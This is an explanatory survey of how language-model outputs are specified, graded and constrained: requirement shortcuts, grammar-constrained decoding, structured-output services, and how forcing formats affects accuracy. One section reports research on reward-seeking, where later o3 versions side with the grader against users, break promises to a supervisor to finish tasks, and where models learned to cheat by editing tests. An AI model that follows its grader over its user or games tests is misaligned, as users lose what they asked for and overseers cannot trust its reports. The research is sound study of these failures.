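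These drops overstate the shortcut, because a short text has less room for 39 requirements however well a model integrates them. Sharma and colleagues found that GPT-5 Mini met 78.8% of single-article requirements in its longer news articles, 29.3% in summaries of those articles, and 37.1% in short articles it wrote directly. Lack of space may therefore explain most of the drop from the longer articles to their summaries. Some requirements also concern details that a good summary should omit, such as a contact address at the end of a recall notice.

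To remove details specific to one article, a model lists features that two similar articles share. Another step finds the requirements that an article meets even when its writer has not seen them, and makes only those harder. More than half of the shared requirements were in this group at first. GPT-5 Mini met 78.2% of the final set in full news articles and 46.5% in the summaries. With requirements drawn from a single article and hardened in the same way, it met 77.5% in full articles but only 35.5% in the summaries. Human judges preferred the new requirements slightly more often than ones that people had written, whereas they had clearly preferred the human-written ones to those from a single article.

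Sharma and colleagues tested finished models and did not use their measure as a training reward. They suggest that training on derived requirements encourages copying. This is plausible because a pasted phrase earns the same reward as a well-constructed story, but their experiments do not establish it.

### Following the grader instead of the user

Besides particular shortcuts, a model can also learn the more general strategy of working out what the grader rewards and providing it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a model that follows its grader behaves the same as one that follows its user whenever the grader rewards what the user wants.

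Højmark and colleagues made them disagree. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on invented documents in which the grader prefers single quotation marks in code and users prefer double ones, and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. The documents describe only what each party prefers, never how a model behaves, so the model cannot simply imitate them. Both copies then wrote code, and the measure was the difference between them:

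gap = rate of single quotes when the grader prefers them − rate when users prefer them

A positive gap means the model agrees with the grader. The main analysis uses log-odds instead of raw rates so that it can still detect changes in features that are already very common or very rare.

They applied the test to versions of OpenAI's o3 without safety training, taken from four stages of one reinforcement learning run. Averaged over three style choices and 14 coding tests, the later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. Gaps for pairs without the grader changed much less, so the later versions had not simply become more responsive to all the documents.

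A second experiment put honesty in conflict with finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed for the work. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Documents in which the grader rewards finishing | Documents in which the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version was more honest than the early one when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty, and far less honest otherwise. This would mean that a model's compliance with the checked requirements in an output specification is poor evidence that it complies with the unchecked ones. In an example Højmark and colleagues selected as an illustration, a user asked for an odd number while metadata in the prompt showed that the grader rewarded even ones, and the model disregarded the user's request.

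The evidence for the trend comes from a single training run, and the increase was mixed on two of the four main coding tests. But a separate experiment supports the link to rewards. It used two open models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the tests. On one style choice, the average gap in favour of the grader was 86 points for the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b and 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, the gap was 15 points for the cheating version and 2 for the original.

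Developers usually correct a model that has learned the wrong goal by adding more varied tasks, but a model that predicts its grader well will score highly on those too. Another remedy, inoculation prompting, explicitly permits the exploit in the training prompt, so that using it no longer means defying the instructions. Højmark and colleagues describe this as a partial fix that can still generalise badly. They suggest repeating their own test during training, since a sudden rise in the gap could be a sign that the reward no longer matches the developers' intentions.

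## How constrained decoding enforces a grammar

Fine-tuning changes how likely a model is to produce each token. Constrained decoding changes which tokens the sampler can choose at all. The software that does this, known as a grammar engine, works in six steps:

1. It compiles the schema into a grammar, once, before generation starts.
2. It tracks the parser state, which is the position that the text so far has reached in the grammar.
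3. It finds every token that could come next in a valid output.
4. It masks the rest by setting their probabilities to zero.
5. It renormalises the remaining probabilities, dividing each by their total so that they add up to one again.
6. It samples a token, appends it to the text and returns to step 2, until it draws the end token.

Most of the difficulty is in step 3. *Machine-Checked Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2026) gives the ideal test, under which a token may come next exactly when some further tokens would complete a valid output:

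text so far + next token + some further tokens = a valid output

A looser test could let the model reach a point where nothing valid can follow, and a stricter one would rule out valid outputs. The paper presents a checker called GreatGramma and a machine-checked proof that it applies this test exactly, given certain conditions on the vocabulary, the parser and the treatment of spaces.

### One field, token by token

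OpenAI illustrates the method with a schema that allows only one field, `value`, which is required and must contain a number. The table shows how the loop might produce `{"value":4.98}`.

| Text so far | Some valid next tokens | Some masked tokens |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | `{`, `{"` | `Here`, `[` |
| `{"` | `val`, `value` | `price`, `}` |
| `{"val` | `ue`, `ue":` | `{`, `id` |
| `{"value":` | `4`, `-` | `"`, `true` |
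| `{"value":4` | `.`, `9`, `}` | `,`, `"` |
| `{"value":4.98` | `0`, `}` | `,`, `.` |
| `{"value":4.98}` | the end token | `,`, `{` |

The set of valid tokens changes at every step. An opening brace is valid at the start but not after `{"val`, and the end token becomes valid only once the object is complete.

Suppose the grammar requires a number after `{"value":`, but the model gives a quotation mark a probability of 60%, `4` 30% and `5` 10%. The quotation mark would begin a string, so the engine masks it, and the probabilities of `4` and `5` rise to 75% and 25%. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) reports that, on a receipt-reading task, two small models wrote prices as strings such as "4.98" or with a dollar sign. With a mask, both produced the correct numbers.

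### Tokens that straddle grammar symbols

The rules of a grammar usually refer to symbols called terminals, such as a quoted string, a number or a colon, which can be longer than one character. Conventional parsing therefore has two stages. A lexer first groups characters into terminals, so `1+2` becomes a number, a plus sign and another number. The parser then checks that the terminals are in a permitted order.

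A model's tokens do not line up with these boundaries. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) calls this problem token misalignment and describes it as the main source of complexity in building an engine.

Sometimes a token covers only part of a terminal. After `{"val`, the parser has received the opening brace but not a complete string, so its state is the same as it was after the brace, and the engine has to use the lexer's state as well. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) gives the example of a grammar with operators named `bvand`, `bvlshr` and `bvor`. Once the model has written `bv`, the lexer's state shows that `a`, `l` or `o` can follow but `x` cannot, while the parser does not advance until the operator is complete.

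A token can also cover several terminals. In the one-field example, `ue":` finishes the field's name and adds the colon. An engine could forbid such tokens, and *Automata-based constraints for language model decoding* (2024) reported that Outlines, a popular open-source engine, did so at the time. In code, that ruled out a token like `r(4`, which ends a function's name, opens a bracket and begins a number. The model could still write the same characters as three separate tokens, but it might be much less likely to, so the ban could change which output was most probable.

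An exact engine has to run the characters of each candidate token through both stages. Vocabularies often contain more than 100,000 tokens, so doing this from scratch at every step would be slow. *Weave of Formal Thought* (2026) describes how Outlines and another engine, SynCode, avoid this by working out in advance which tokens are valid in each state and looking up the answer during generation.

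### Finite-state machines and context-free grammars

Some engines compile a schema into a finite-state machine, which has a fixed number of states and no other memory. The machine can check text against any regular expression, a compact notation for text patterns. This is enough for the one-field schema, which needs a state for each position in `{"value":` and a few more for the number.

A finite-state machine cannot check that brackets match when they can be nested to any depth. Suppose a machine with ten states reads a row of opening brackets. There are eleven possible counts from zero to ten, so at least two must leave the machine in the same state. If those are three and seven, and the machine accepts three closing brackets after three opening ones, it will also accept three after seven, which leaves four unclosed. Adding states increases the depth at which this happens but does not prevent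 it.

A context-free grammar can handle any depth because its rules can refer to themselves:

list → `[` `]` or `[` list `]`

The parser for such a grammar has a stack, a memory that grows as needed. The parser adds an entry to the stack for every opening bracket and removes one for every closing bracket. The end token is valid only when the stack is empty.

Recursive schemas raise the same issue. OpenAI's example describes a web page as a component that contains other components, which can contain more. A finite-state machine can cover such a schema only up to a fixed depth, with a separate set of states for each level. The recall notice has four fields and no nesting, so either type would work.

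### Structured outputs at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

OpenAI introduced Structured Outputs in August 2024. Its earlier JSON mode ensured that output was valid JSON, but not that it matched a particular schema. On one benchmark, an older model, gpt-4-0613, scored below 40%, while training brought OpenAI's new model to 93% and a mask raised it to 100%. The rise to 93% therefore reflects both a better model and better training, and only the last seven points come from masking.

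*Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) tested models on about 100 tasks, each with its own schema. Models did best with a grammar built from that task's schema, less well with a general JSON grammar, and worst with no mask.

OpenAI still warns of refusals, truncated output and wrong values in its current documentation. A refusal arrives in a separate field, so software can detect it. Wrong values are a particular risk when the input has little to do with the schema, because the model still has to fill in every field. If the laboratory report omitted the heater's batch number, the model might invent one. If the schema allows null for that field, the model can return null instead.

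Anthropic's *Structured outputs* and Google's *Structured outputs* describe similar services, but each service supports a different part of JSON Schema, the standard language for writing schemas.

| Feature | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive schemas | yes | no | yes |
| Minimum and maximum for numbers | yes | no | yes |
| Number of items in a list | minimum and maximum | only a minimum of 0 or 1 | minimum and maximum |
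| Patterns for strings | regular expressions | simple regular expressions | not listed |
| Optional fields | only by allowing null | up to 24 per request | yes |
| Size | 5,000 fields, 10 levels of nesting | limits on complexity, 180 seconds to compile | may reject very large or deeply nested schemas |

Anthropic limits the number of optional fields because each one roughly doubles part of the grammar, which has to cover outputs with and without that field. OpenAI and Anthropic return an error if a schema uses an unsupported feature, so developers find out before generation starts.

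Anthropic also documents an exception to its guarantee for fields that must take a value from a fixed list. The output may differ from the listed value in capitalisation, typically in the first letter of a word after a space. The hazard "electric shock" could come back as "electric Shock", so the manufacturer's software should ignore case when it compares the output with the list. Google advises developers to validate the values in every output, which is sensible with all three services.

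### How much of JSON Schema the engines cover

An engine can accept a schema without enforcing all of it. If a schema limits a list to five items and the engine ignores the limit, the mask will allow a sixth item. The output will then be valid only if the model happens to end the list by the fifth.

Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *JSONSchemaBench*, therefore distinguish three kinds of coverage:

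- Declared coverage is the share of schemas that an engine accepts without an error.
- Empirical coverage is the share for which the outputs in a test comply with the schema.
- True coverage is the share for which the engine's grammar allows every valid output and no invalid one.

The schema with the ignored limit counts towards declared coverage and perhaps empirical coverage, but not true coverage. Geng and colleagues could not measure true coverage directly, because a schema usually has infinitely many valid outputs.

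The benchmark contains 9,558 real schemas from sources such as GitHub projects and configuration files. The table shows results for GitHub schemas with 10 to 30 fields and with 100 to 500 fields. The first four engines are open source and were run with Llama 3.2 1B, as were the unmasked runs. OpenAI's service used its own model, so its empirical coverage is hard to compare with that of the other engines.

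| Engine | 10–30 fields: declared | 10–30 fields: empirical | 100–500 fields: declared | 100–500 fields: empirical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | 90% | 86% | 60% | 41% |
| llama.cpp | 85% | 75% | 61% | 39% |
| XGrammar | 91% | 79% | 69% | 28% |
| Outlines | 86% | 59% | 47% | 3% |
| OpenAI | 30% | 29% | 9% | 9% |
| No mask | 100% | 65% | 100% | 13% |

OpenAI's service rejected most schemas but was very reliable with those it accepted. Outlines failed on many schemas because it exceeded a 40-second time limit. Guidance had the highest empirical coverage on six of the benchmark's eight tested collections. That result warrants some caution because the benchmark is published in the Guidance project's code repository.

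Geng and colleagues used the official JSON Schema test suite, which has 45 categories of examples marked valid or invalid, to get closer to true coverage. XGrammar failed to compile schemas in only 3 categories but let invalid examples through in 38. Guidance failed to compile schemas in 25 categories but let invalid examples through in only 1. Guidance's approach is safer for a developer who relies on the guarantee, because an error message is easier to handle than a requirement that silently goes unenforced.

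Masking can also speed up generation. When only one continuation is valid, such as the rest of a field's name, an engine can insert it without running the model. On the schemas with 10 to 30 fields, Guidance took a median of 7.4 milliseconds per token, compared with 15.8 for the unmasked model and 39.8 for Outlines.

These figures date from early 2025, and some are probably obsolete. *XGrammar-2* (2026) reports compiling most of the benchmark's schemas within a millisecond. Google's *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API* announced JSON Schema support across its current models, so Gemini's 7% empirical coverage on the schemas with 10 to 30 fields is unlikely to hold today.

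In Chavan's newer test of five small models on 14 tasks, each model produced valid output on 11 to 14 tasks without a mask and on all 14 with either Outlines or XGrammar. XGrammar compiled each schema in 4 to 8 milliseconds, while Outlines took 2 to 5 seconds on average and up to 19.5 seconds. One task required two function calls, one to search the web and one to send an email. The smallest model left out the email every time, but its output was still valid because the schema required at least one call. Another model made both calls under a mask, but the body of its email was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

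Large schemas remain a problem for commercial services. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on extracting data from 35 PDF documents under five schemas. With the schema only in the prompt, 107 of 210 outputs were valid. With the companies' structured modes, the number fell to 77.

Most of that drop came from one schema for résumés, which had produced 26 valid outputs from prompts alone but was rejected by all three companies' structured modes. Without the résumés, the total fell from 81 to 77 out of 168. Individual models changed much more, in both directions. The two Claude models fell from 12 and 15 valid outputs to 5 each, whereas GPT-5.2's share of correct fields on research papers rose from 6% to 51%. A financial schema with 369 fields produced no valid output in either mode. OpenAI's current limit is 5,000 fields,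 so a schema within the stated limits may still be too large in practice.

### Masks for code

A schema's grammar stays the same throughout an output, but in code, what can come next also depends on what the program has already declared. If `count` is a number, passing it to a function that expects text is an error, even though the syntax is correct. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) notes that most compilation failures come from type errors like this one rather than syntax errors, so a mask that enforces only syntax doesn't prevent most of them.

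A type-aware engine samples a token, adds it to the program and checks whether the result could still become a correctly typed program. If not, the engine rejects the token and samples another. The check is difficult because an unfinished expression can still change its type. For example, the number `count` has the wrong type where text is expected, but the model might go on to write `count.toString()`, which converts it to text. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (2025) uses a search to determine whether a partial expression can still reach the required type. The method significantly improved code from models with 2 billion to 34 billion parameters.

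Extending this to other languages takes a lot of work, because someone has to rebuild each language's rules in a form that works on unfinished programs. *Generative Compilation* (2026) found no engine that does this for Rust's borrow and lifetime rules, which govern how parts of a program share memory. It instead runs the existing compiler on partial programs during generation.

A small language makes stronger guarantees possible. In *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding*, Li, Rahili and Zhao (2025) generated scripts for a video game in sLua, a strictly typed variant of Lua. The scripts had to work the first time because no programmer would see them before the game ran them.

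Their engine uses a tree of small parsers, each for one construct, such as an expression that produces text. When the program reaches such an expression, the engine fills in that parser's grammar with the variables and functions available at that point that can produce text. The model therefore cannot use an undeclared name or a value of the wrong type. If several constructs are possible, the tree has a branch for each, and the engine removes branches as the code rules them out.

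At each step, the tree supplies a regular expression for the next segment of code. A pattern for "one or more digits" would match 1, 12 and 123 without marking where the number ends, so the engine adds the symbol that must follow, such as a closing bracket. A token can also span two segments. If the model generates `({` when the current segment ends at `(`, the engine removes the token and requires the next one to begin with `(`, so that the model can generate `({` again as a single token. Li and colleagues call this token healing.

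The paper proves that every script the method finishes will stop and run in the game without errors. The proof depends on the design of the game's programming interface and on excluding some features from the language, including recursive functions and data structures that grow. It does not cover whether a script does what its description promises, which has to be checked with tests or proofs about program behaviour.

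Constrained decoding also does not ensure that generation finishes. In 80 attempts, the method failed only when the model reached 1,500 tokens without completing a script, usually because it was repeating itself. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no mask but a chance to correct its errors, produced 38 sets of scripts with quality scores of 90 or above, slightly more than the 33 from the masked Qwen model, which had the same chance. However, Claude 3.5 Sonnet also judged the scripts and may have favoured its own.

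The guarantee also slowed generation from 18.9 to 7.6 tokens per second. Two methods that compile every new pattern in advance were slower still, at 2.0 and 1.5 tokens per second. Compiling in advance saves time for a JSON schema because the engine reuses the result throughout the output, but in code the pattern changes with every segment. Li and colleagues' engine saves time by checking tokens only as the model proposes them, and the first proposal is usually valid.

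### Applying a mask to the recall notice

A schema can enforce the three requirements that are easy to express in a grammar: the four fields, the list of hazards and the ban on digits. The pattern `^[^0-9]*$` enforces the ban by matching only text without the characters 0 to 9. Google does not list patterns among its supported features, so a developer using its service should check for digits afterwards.

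The two exact phrases are awkward if they can appear anywhere, but simple if their positions are fixed:

`^Stop using this heater[^0-9]*Contact the retailer\.$`

This pattern makes the summary start with the first phrase and end with the second, with no digits in between. It is stricter than the original requirement, but opening a recall notice with the warning and closing it with the contact instruction does little harm.

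The word limit is where a grammar becomes unwieldy, because it has to track every running total. JSON Schema can limit the number of characters in a string but has no keyword for words. A pattern could count them:

`^(\S+ ){119,149}\S+$`

This pattern matches 119 to 149 words, each followed by a space, and then a final word. Anthropic excludes complex patterns with large ranges like this one. Even if an engine accepts the pattern, the mask can only force the summary to end after the 150th word, whether or not the sentence is finished. It is better to count the words afterwards and try again if necessary.

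A grammar cannot require a calm tone or claims that the test report supports, because it defines which strings are valid without regard to their meaning. But the manufacturer can build a new schema for each notice and include facts its software already has. If the test report covers two batches, the schema can limit the batch field to those two numbers, so the model cannot invent another. The schema can also make the summary repeat the product's name, which a fixed grammar cannot do. If the software has the name beforehand, it can put it into the patterns for both the name and summary fields.

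With the phrases in fixed positions, a mask enforces four of the seven requirements. If the model meets each remaining requirement 95% of the time, and failures are independent, about 86% of finished notices will meet the whole specification, compared with 81% when the mask enforces only three. This assumes the mask doesn't make the remaining requirements harder to meet.

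## What forcing a format does to the content

A mask can make the recall notice's other requirements harder to meet. Suppose the model has written "The fault affects heaters made in" and is about to add a year in figures. Because digits are banned, it has to finish the sentence differently, perhaps with "early spring", whether or not the test report supports that. A person who knew about the ban would have worded the sentence differently from the start.

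### Why a mask distorts the odds between outputs

Ideally, enforcing a format would remove the invalid outputs and leave the odds between the valid ones alone. Statisticians call this conditioning on validity. It raises every valid output's probability by the same factor:

p(y | valid) = p(y) ÷ P(valid)

Masking differs from conditioning, as an example in *The Parser Already Knows* shows. The outputs are strings of five bits. A string that starts with 1 can continue in any way, but one that starts with 0 must be 00000, so there are 17 valid strings. The model gives 0 and 1 equal probability at every step, so all 32 possible strings are equally likely. Conditioning would give each valid string a probability of 1/17. With a mask, the model still starts with 0 half the time, because a valid string can start that way. The mask then forces the other four bits to be 0, so 00000 comes out half the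 time. The other 16 valid strings each have a probability of 1/32.

Write Zₜ for the total probability that the model gives to the permitted tokens at step t. A mask divides by this total at every step, so the probability of a valid output becomes:

q(y) = p(y) ÷ (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Zₙ)

For 00000, Z is 1 at the first step and 1/2 at each of the other four, so the mask multiplies the string's probability by 16. For a string that starts with 1, every Z is 1 and the probability doesn't change. Masking therefore favours outputs where the model repeatedly gave high probability to invalid tokens.

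The same thing happens in code. *AdapTrack* (Li, Li et al., 2025) describes a developer who wants the rank of a matrix in PyTorch, a machine-learning library. The installed version has replaced `matrix_rank` with `linalg.matrix_rank`. The model gives the old name a probability of 57%, the new one 19%, and `matrix_power`, which does something else, 0.2%. A mask that admits only existing functions must allow the token `matrix`, because `matrix_power` also starts with it. After `matrix_`, the model gives `rank` a probability of 99.6%, but the mask removes it and the model usually writes `power` instead. As a result, `matrix_power` ends up at 58% and the correct function at 20%. Conditioning would have kept the original odds between them, about 96 to 1 in favour of the correct function.

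To condition exactly, the software would have to draw each token v with this probability:

p(v | text so far, valid) = p(v | text so far) × P(valid finish after v) ÷ P(valid finish from the text so far)

For a first bit of 0, that is (1/2 × 1/16) ÷ (17/32) = 1/17. A mask checks only whether a valid finish after v is possible, not how likely it is.

The probability that a partial output will be completed validly is the sum of the model's probabilities for every valid continuation. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible continuations of 200 tokens. The grammar provides no general shortcut for computing the sum, because the model's probabilities depend on all the earlier text, not just on the parser state. The five-bit case is easy because its model gives every bit the same probability regardless of what came before.

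Some masking causes no distortion. If every valid recall notice begins with `{"product":"`, forcing those characters raises the probability of every notice by the same factor. The relative odds change only where valid outputs diverge and the mask removes more probability from some of them than from others.

### Correcting the distortion

Rejection sampling exactly preserves the model's relative probabilities among valid outputs. The software generates without a mask, discards any invalid output and tries again. This takes 1 ÷ P(valid) attempts on average, which is about 1.9 for the five-bit strings and would be 1.08 for a model that follows its schema 93% of the time, as OpenAI's did after training. But if only one output in a thousand is valid, the average is a thousand attempts, and no fixed number of attempts guarantees a valid output.

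ASAp, an adaptive sampling method, records the dead ends it meets and steers later samples away from them. *The Parser Already Knows* tested it on 14 small grammars for expressions about binary numbers. ASAp took 16.6 seconds per output, compared with 3.0 for a plain mask. With a cap of 100 samples per grammar, its outputs were still further from the correct distribution than the mask's on 11 of the 14 grammars. On a full grammar for database queries, ASAp took about 84 minutes to produce a single output.

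Sequential Monte Carlo generates many partial outputs in parallel. At each step it multiplies each output's weight by that output's Z, and it occasionally copies outputs with high weights and drops those with low weights. In the five-bit example, half of the strings start with 0 and finish with a weight of 1/16, while the rest keep a weight of 1. The string 00000 then has 1/17 of the total weight, which is correct. The result is only approximate when the number of partial outputs is limited, and the model has to process each of them.

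AdapTrack uses backtracking. Once the mask has removed `rank`, it recalculates the probability of the first token, `matrix`, which falls from 60.5% to 0.55%. It therefore keeps `matrix` with a probability of 0.9% (0.55 ÷ 60.5), and otherwise goes back and chooses a different first token. It assumes that any unexplored text can be completed validly, so it corrects only for the dead ends it has already reached. Li and colleagues report relative improvements over plain masking of up to 361% on a test built around renamed functions, up to 39% on real code that uses such functions, and less than 8% on two general programming tests. Distortion seems to matter most when the mask rules out the model's first choice.

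*The Parser Already Knows*, from August 2026, proposes doing the work in advance. Its method, SHIM, draws 1,000 unmasked outputs for each grammar and records whether each one was valid. It then fits a small statistical model that predicts validity from the parser state, the lexer state and the next token. During generation, the software multiplies the probability of each permitted token by this prediction, so the mask's guarantee still holds. Fitting takes at most five minutes. A simple version took 2.5 seconds per output and came closer to the correct distribution than the mask did on 12 of the 14 grammars and three of four database queries. All the tests used one older model with 7 billion parameters.

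The SHIM tests measured how closely the outputs matched the model's own distribution, not whether they were correct. Even exact conditioning produces only what the model would have written in the required format, so a better sampler will not help if the model reasons less well in JSON than in plain text.

### Whether the request or the mask lowers accuracy

Models often answer less accurately when they have to use a particular format, and researchers disagree about why. Separating the possible causes takes three runs: one with a plain prompt, one with a prompt that asks for the format, and one that uses the second prompt and also masks the output tokens that would break the format.

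In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) had six open-weight models with 3 to 32 billion parameters solve maths, science and logic problems in JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. Asking for the format lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and enforcing it with a mask lowered accuracy by another 1.6. Of the 39 combinations of model, task and format with a statistically significant effect, 36 showed it without the mask. Adding examples or a description of the schema to the prompt did not close the gap.

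Asking for a format may cause models to reason less before they answer. In Lee and colleagues' data, 71% of the formatted answers were shorter than the plain ones. Correct answers became wrong most often where the length had changed most, in either direction. Some of these changes would have happened without the format request, because each comparison used one random sample per prompt.

Three recent closed models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, scored slightly better on average when the prompt asked for a format, and JSON masks did not lower their average scores. But with an XML mask, GPT-5.4 nano lost 59 points on maths. It filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." Lee and colleagues suggest that the model's training in structured output had focused on JSON. Developers who use an unusual grammar should therefore test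 it, even with a recent model.

*Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, October 2026) argues that masks with a suitable grammar do no harm and often help. The argument holds the prompt, the expected format and the model's reasoning fixed. A mask then divides the probability of the correct answer, like that of any valid output, by the product of the Zs. No Z can be greater than 1, so the mask never makes the correct answer less likely, and it makes that answer more likely if it removes any token with a positive probability along the way.

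The argument requires that the correct answer satisfy the grammar and that scoring be strict, meaning a right answer in the wrong format counts as wrong. With strict scoring, the inequality also applies to complete outputs that include their reasoning, as long as the mask allows everything the checker accepts.

This is consistent with the five-bit example, because a mask can be harmless compared with no mask and still be worse than exact conditioning. If the correct string is 10110, a mask leaves its probability at 1/32, the same as with no mask, whereas conditioning would have raised it to 1/17.

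In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, models almost always scored higher with masking than without it, but some of the gains come from how the experiments were set up. When Gemma 2 9B had to reason inside a JSON object, masking raised its score on school maths from 0% to 87%. Without a mask, almost none of its outputs parsed. A common fault in such unmasked runs was to wrap the JSON in a Markdown code fence, which many programs would strip off.

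Some masks also contained information about the answer. One task was to join the last letters of four names, and the mask allowed only four-letter answers. When Llama 3 8B reasoned in plain text and then wrote its answer as JSON, enforcing the format alone left its accuracy at 53.6%, while also requiring four letters raised it to 71.0%. In one published example, a model listed the letters o, y, a and a but answered "oya", and the mask changed this to "oyaa". The technique is useful, but the gain comes from knowing how long the answer should be. On the same task, enforcing the format alone raised the accuracy of ten models by an average of 1.6 points, and most of that gain came from a single model.

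### Why the studies seem to disagree

In *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026) attribute the loss of accuracy mainly to masking. On 500 competition maths problems, asking six models for JSON lowered accuracy by an average of 3 points, and masking lowered it by another 20. They argue that the damage comes from low values of Z. If a model is about to write "The answer is", an opening brace has little probability, and forcing one pushes the model into text it would rarely produce.

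Every valid output starts with the opening brace, so forcing that brace does not change the relative odds of valid outputs. It does commit the model to working out the answer inside JSON, but exact conditioning would do the same.

Most of the apparent damage comes from how the answers were scored. In the 20-point figure, right answers from the unmasked runs count in any format. The same paper reports how often the answer was both right and in valid JSON.

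| Model size | Plain prompt | JSON requested, right in any format | JSON requested, right and valid | JSON requested, with a mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 24.6% | 20.6% | 6.4% | 6.0% |
| 1.5B | 45.6% | 41.4% | 15.0% | 15.0% |
| 3B | 54.2% | 50.3% | 30.0% | 33.4% |
| 7B | 71.4% | 71.2% | 40.4% | 43.6% |
| 8B | 39.2% | 38.0% | 27.0% | 28.6% |
| 14B | 76.0% | 70.8% | 47.0% | 47.6% |

The last two columns are almost the same. Without the mask, the models got many more answers right, but a program that needs valid JSON could not have used the extra correct answers.

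Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, found a similar pattern in three models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters. A mask raised the share of valid outputs from 61.5% to 100% but lowered the share of correct answers from 19.7% to 11.0%. The share that was both correct and usable barely changed, from 12.0% to 11.0%. Ray attributes the loss to small models having little spare capacity for formatting while solving a problem.

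The next table shows how much the mask changed accuracy, in percentage points, under each way of scoring.

| Comparison | Right answers in any format | Right and valid |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, all three reasoning tasks | −1.6 | not reported |
| Reddy and colleagues, competition maths | −19.7 | +1.4 |
| Ray, five simple tasks | −8.7 | −1.0 |
| Nguyen and colleagues, letter task, reasoning before the JSON | not reported | +1.6 |
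| Nguyen and colleagues, letter task, reasoning inside the JSON | not reported | +11.3 |

The studies therefore mostly agree once the scoring is the same. Masking roughly breaks even or helps on average when only valid outputs count, but it lowers scores when right answers count in any format. In Lee and colleagues' tests, masking raised the share of valid outputs from 56% to 92%, so it would probably have scored better there too if only valid outputs had counted.

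Studies still disagree about how much forcing a format lowers scores. On the same 500 maths problems answered in JSON, masking lowered scores by about 4 points on average for the models Lee and colleagues tested, compared with 20 for those Reddy and colleagues tested. Reddy and colleagues used older models and a schema that split the reasoning into a list of steps, whereas Lee and colleagues' schema used a single free-text field. No experiment shows which of these differences matters.

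Some results go against the overall pattern even with strict scoring. Reddy and colleagues' 14B model fell from 91.1% to 86.4% on school maths, and a 3B model in Ray's study lost 15 points.

In Ray's calendar test, a 1.5B model turned 200 requests into calendar entries. Every output was valid both with only a prompt and with a mask, but 91.5% were correct with only a prompt, compared with 48.0% with a mask. Nearly all the errors were wrong durations, such as 180 minutes for a 30-minute meeting.

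Removing invalid outputs cannot explain this. All 200 outputs were valid without the mask, so the true rate of invalid ones is probably below 1.5%, and a mask that only removes invalid outputs cannot change accuracy by more than that rate. Either this mask also excluded text that the validator would have accepted, or the two runs differed in some other way. The first is possible because engines often fix the order of fields or the spacing, while validators ignore both. Ray does not isolate the cause. A calendar program would have accepted every wrong entry, so a developer who adds a mask should compare the content before and after, even if the format was already perfect.

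### Reasoning first, formatting second

All four papers found that models usually do better if they work out the answer before formatting it. A developer can separate these steps with two calls, the first to get a plain answer and the second to convert it to the required format. A single call can also work if the model reasons freely first and the mask applies only to the final object.

Lee and colleagues compared using two model calls with using one, across 72 combinations of model, task and format. Two calls were significantly more accurate in 42 combinations and less accurate in 2. Letting the model think before giving a single formatted answer helped in 43 and hurt in 11. On writing tasks, asking for LaTeX lowered quality by 5 to 16 points. A second call reduced that loss to between 0.5 and 7 points, but thinking first did not reliably help.

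In Reddy and colleagues' method, draft-conditioned constrained decoding, the model writes a plain draft in the first call. The second call includes that draft in the prompt, and only then is a mask applied. On the competition problems, the method recovered 11 of the 28 points the 14B model had lost and 23 of the 31 the 1.5B model had lost. Extra tokens account for part of this, since the 1.5B model gained only 3 points when both methods had the same total token allowance.

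The second call also introduced errors. Between 16% and 27% of correct drafts led to wrong final answers. One reason may be that the schema required the model to rewrite its steps as well as copy the answer.

Nguyen and colleagues' results let us compare three arrangements that all use the same kind of mask on the answer. The table gives average accuracy on school maths for nine models.

| Arrangement | Accuracy |
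|---|---|
| Reasoning inside a JSON field | 81.2% |
| Plain reasoning, then a second call for the JSON | 83.5% |
| Plain reasoning, then JSON in the same call | 85.0% |

The difference can be far larger. On the task with four names, Llama 3 8B scored 2% when it reasoned inside the JSON and 71% when it reasoned first and wrote the JSON at the end of the same call. Reasoning first in a single call adds fewer than 15 tokens, so it is the natural option to try first, but it is not always enough. When Reddy and colleagues let a small reasoning model think freely and masked only its answer, it scored 51% on the competition problems, versus 63% with an unformatted answer. Passing the draft to a second small model for formatting restored the score to 63%.

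Most of these tasks are puzzles with one right answer, and Lee and colleagues expect smaller effects when a model only has to extract information. In the recall notice, choosing the hazard takes the most reasoning, because the model has to interpret the test report. The model could therefore discuss the report and draft the summary in plain text before a mask restricts its output.

The manufacturer's software can do much of the formatting itself. It already has the product name and batch number, and a standard JSON library can put any summary into a valid object, so only the hazard needs a mask. Without a mask on the summary, however, the model could write digits despite the ban, so a verifier would have to check for them afterwards. If a second model call does the conversion instead, the software should compare the final summary with the draft, because that call may change the wording.

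## Conflicting requirements, refusals and silent changes

Some failures come from conflicting requirements and have little to do with how well a model can write. The recall notice's summary must not contain digits. Suppose the manufacturer adds a rule that the summary must repeat the product's name, and the next product recalled is the Hearth 300. No summary can meet both rules, and better prompts, training or masks cannot resolve the contradiction.

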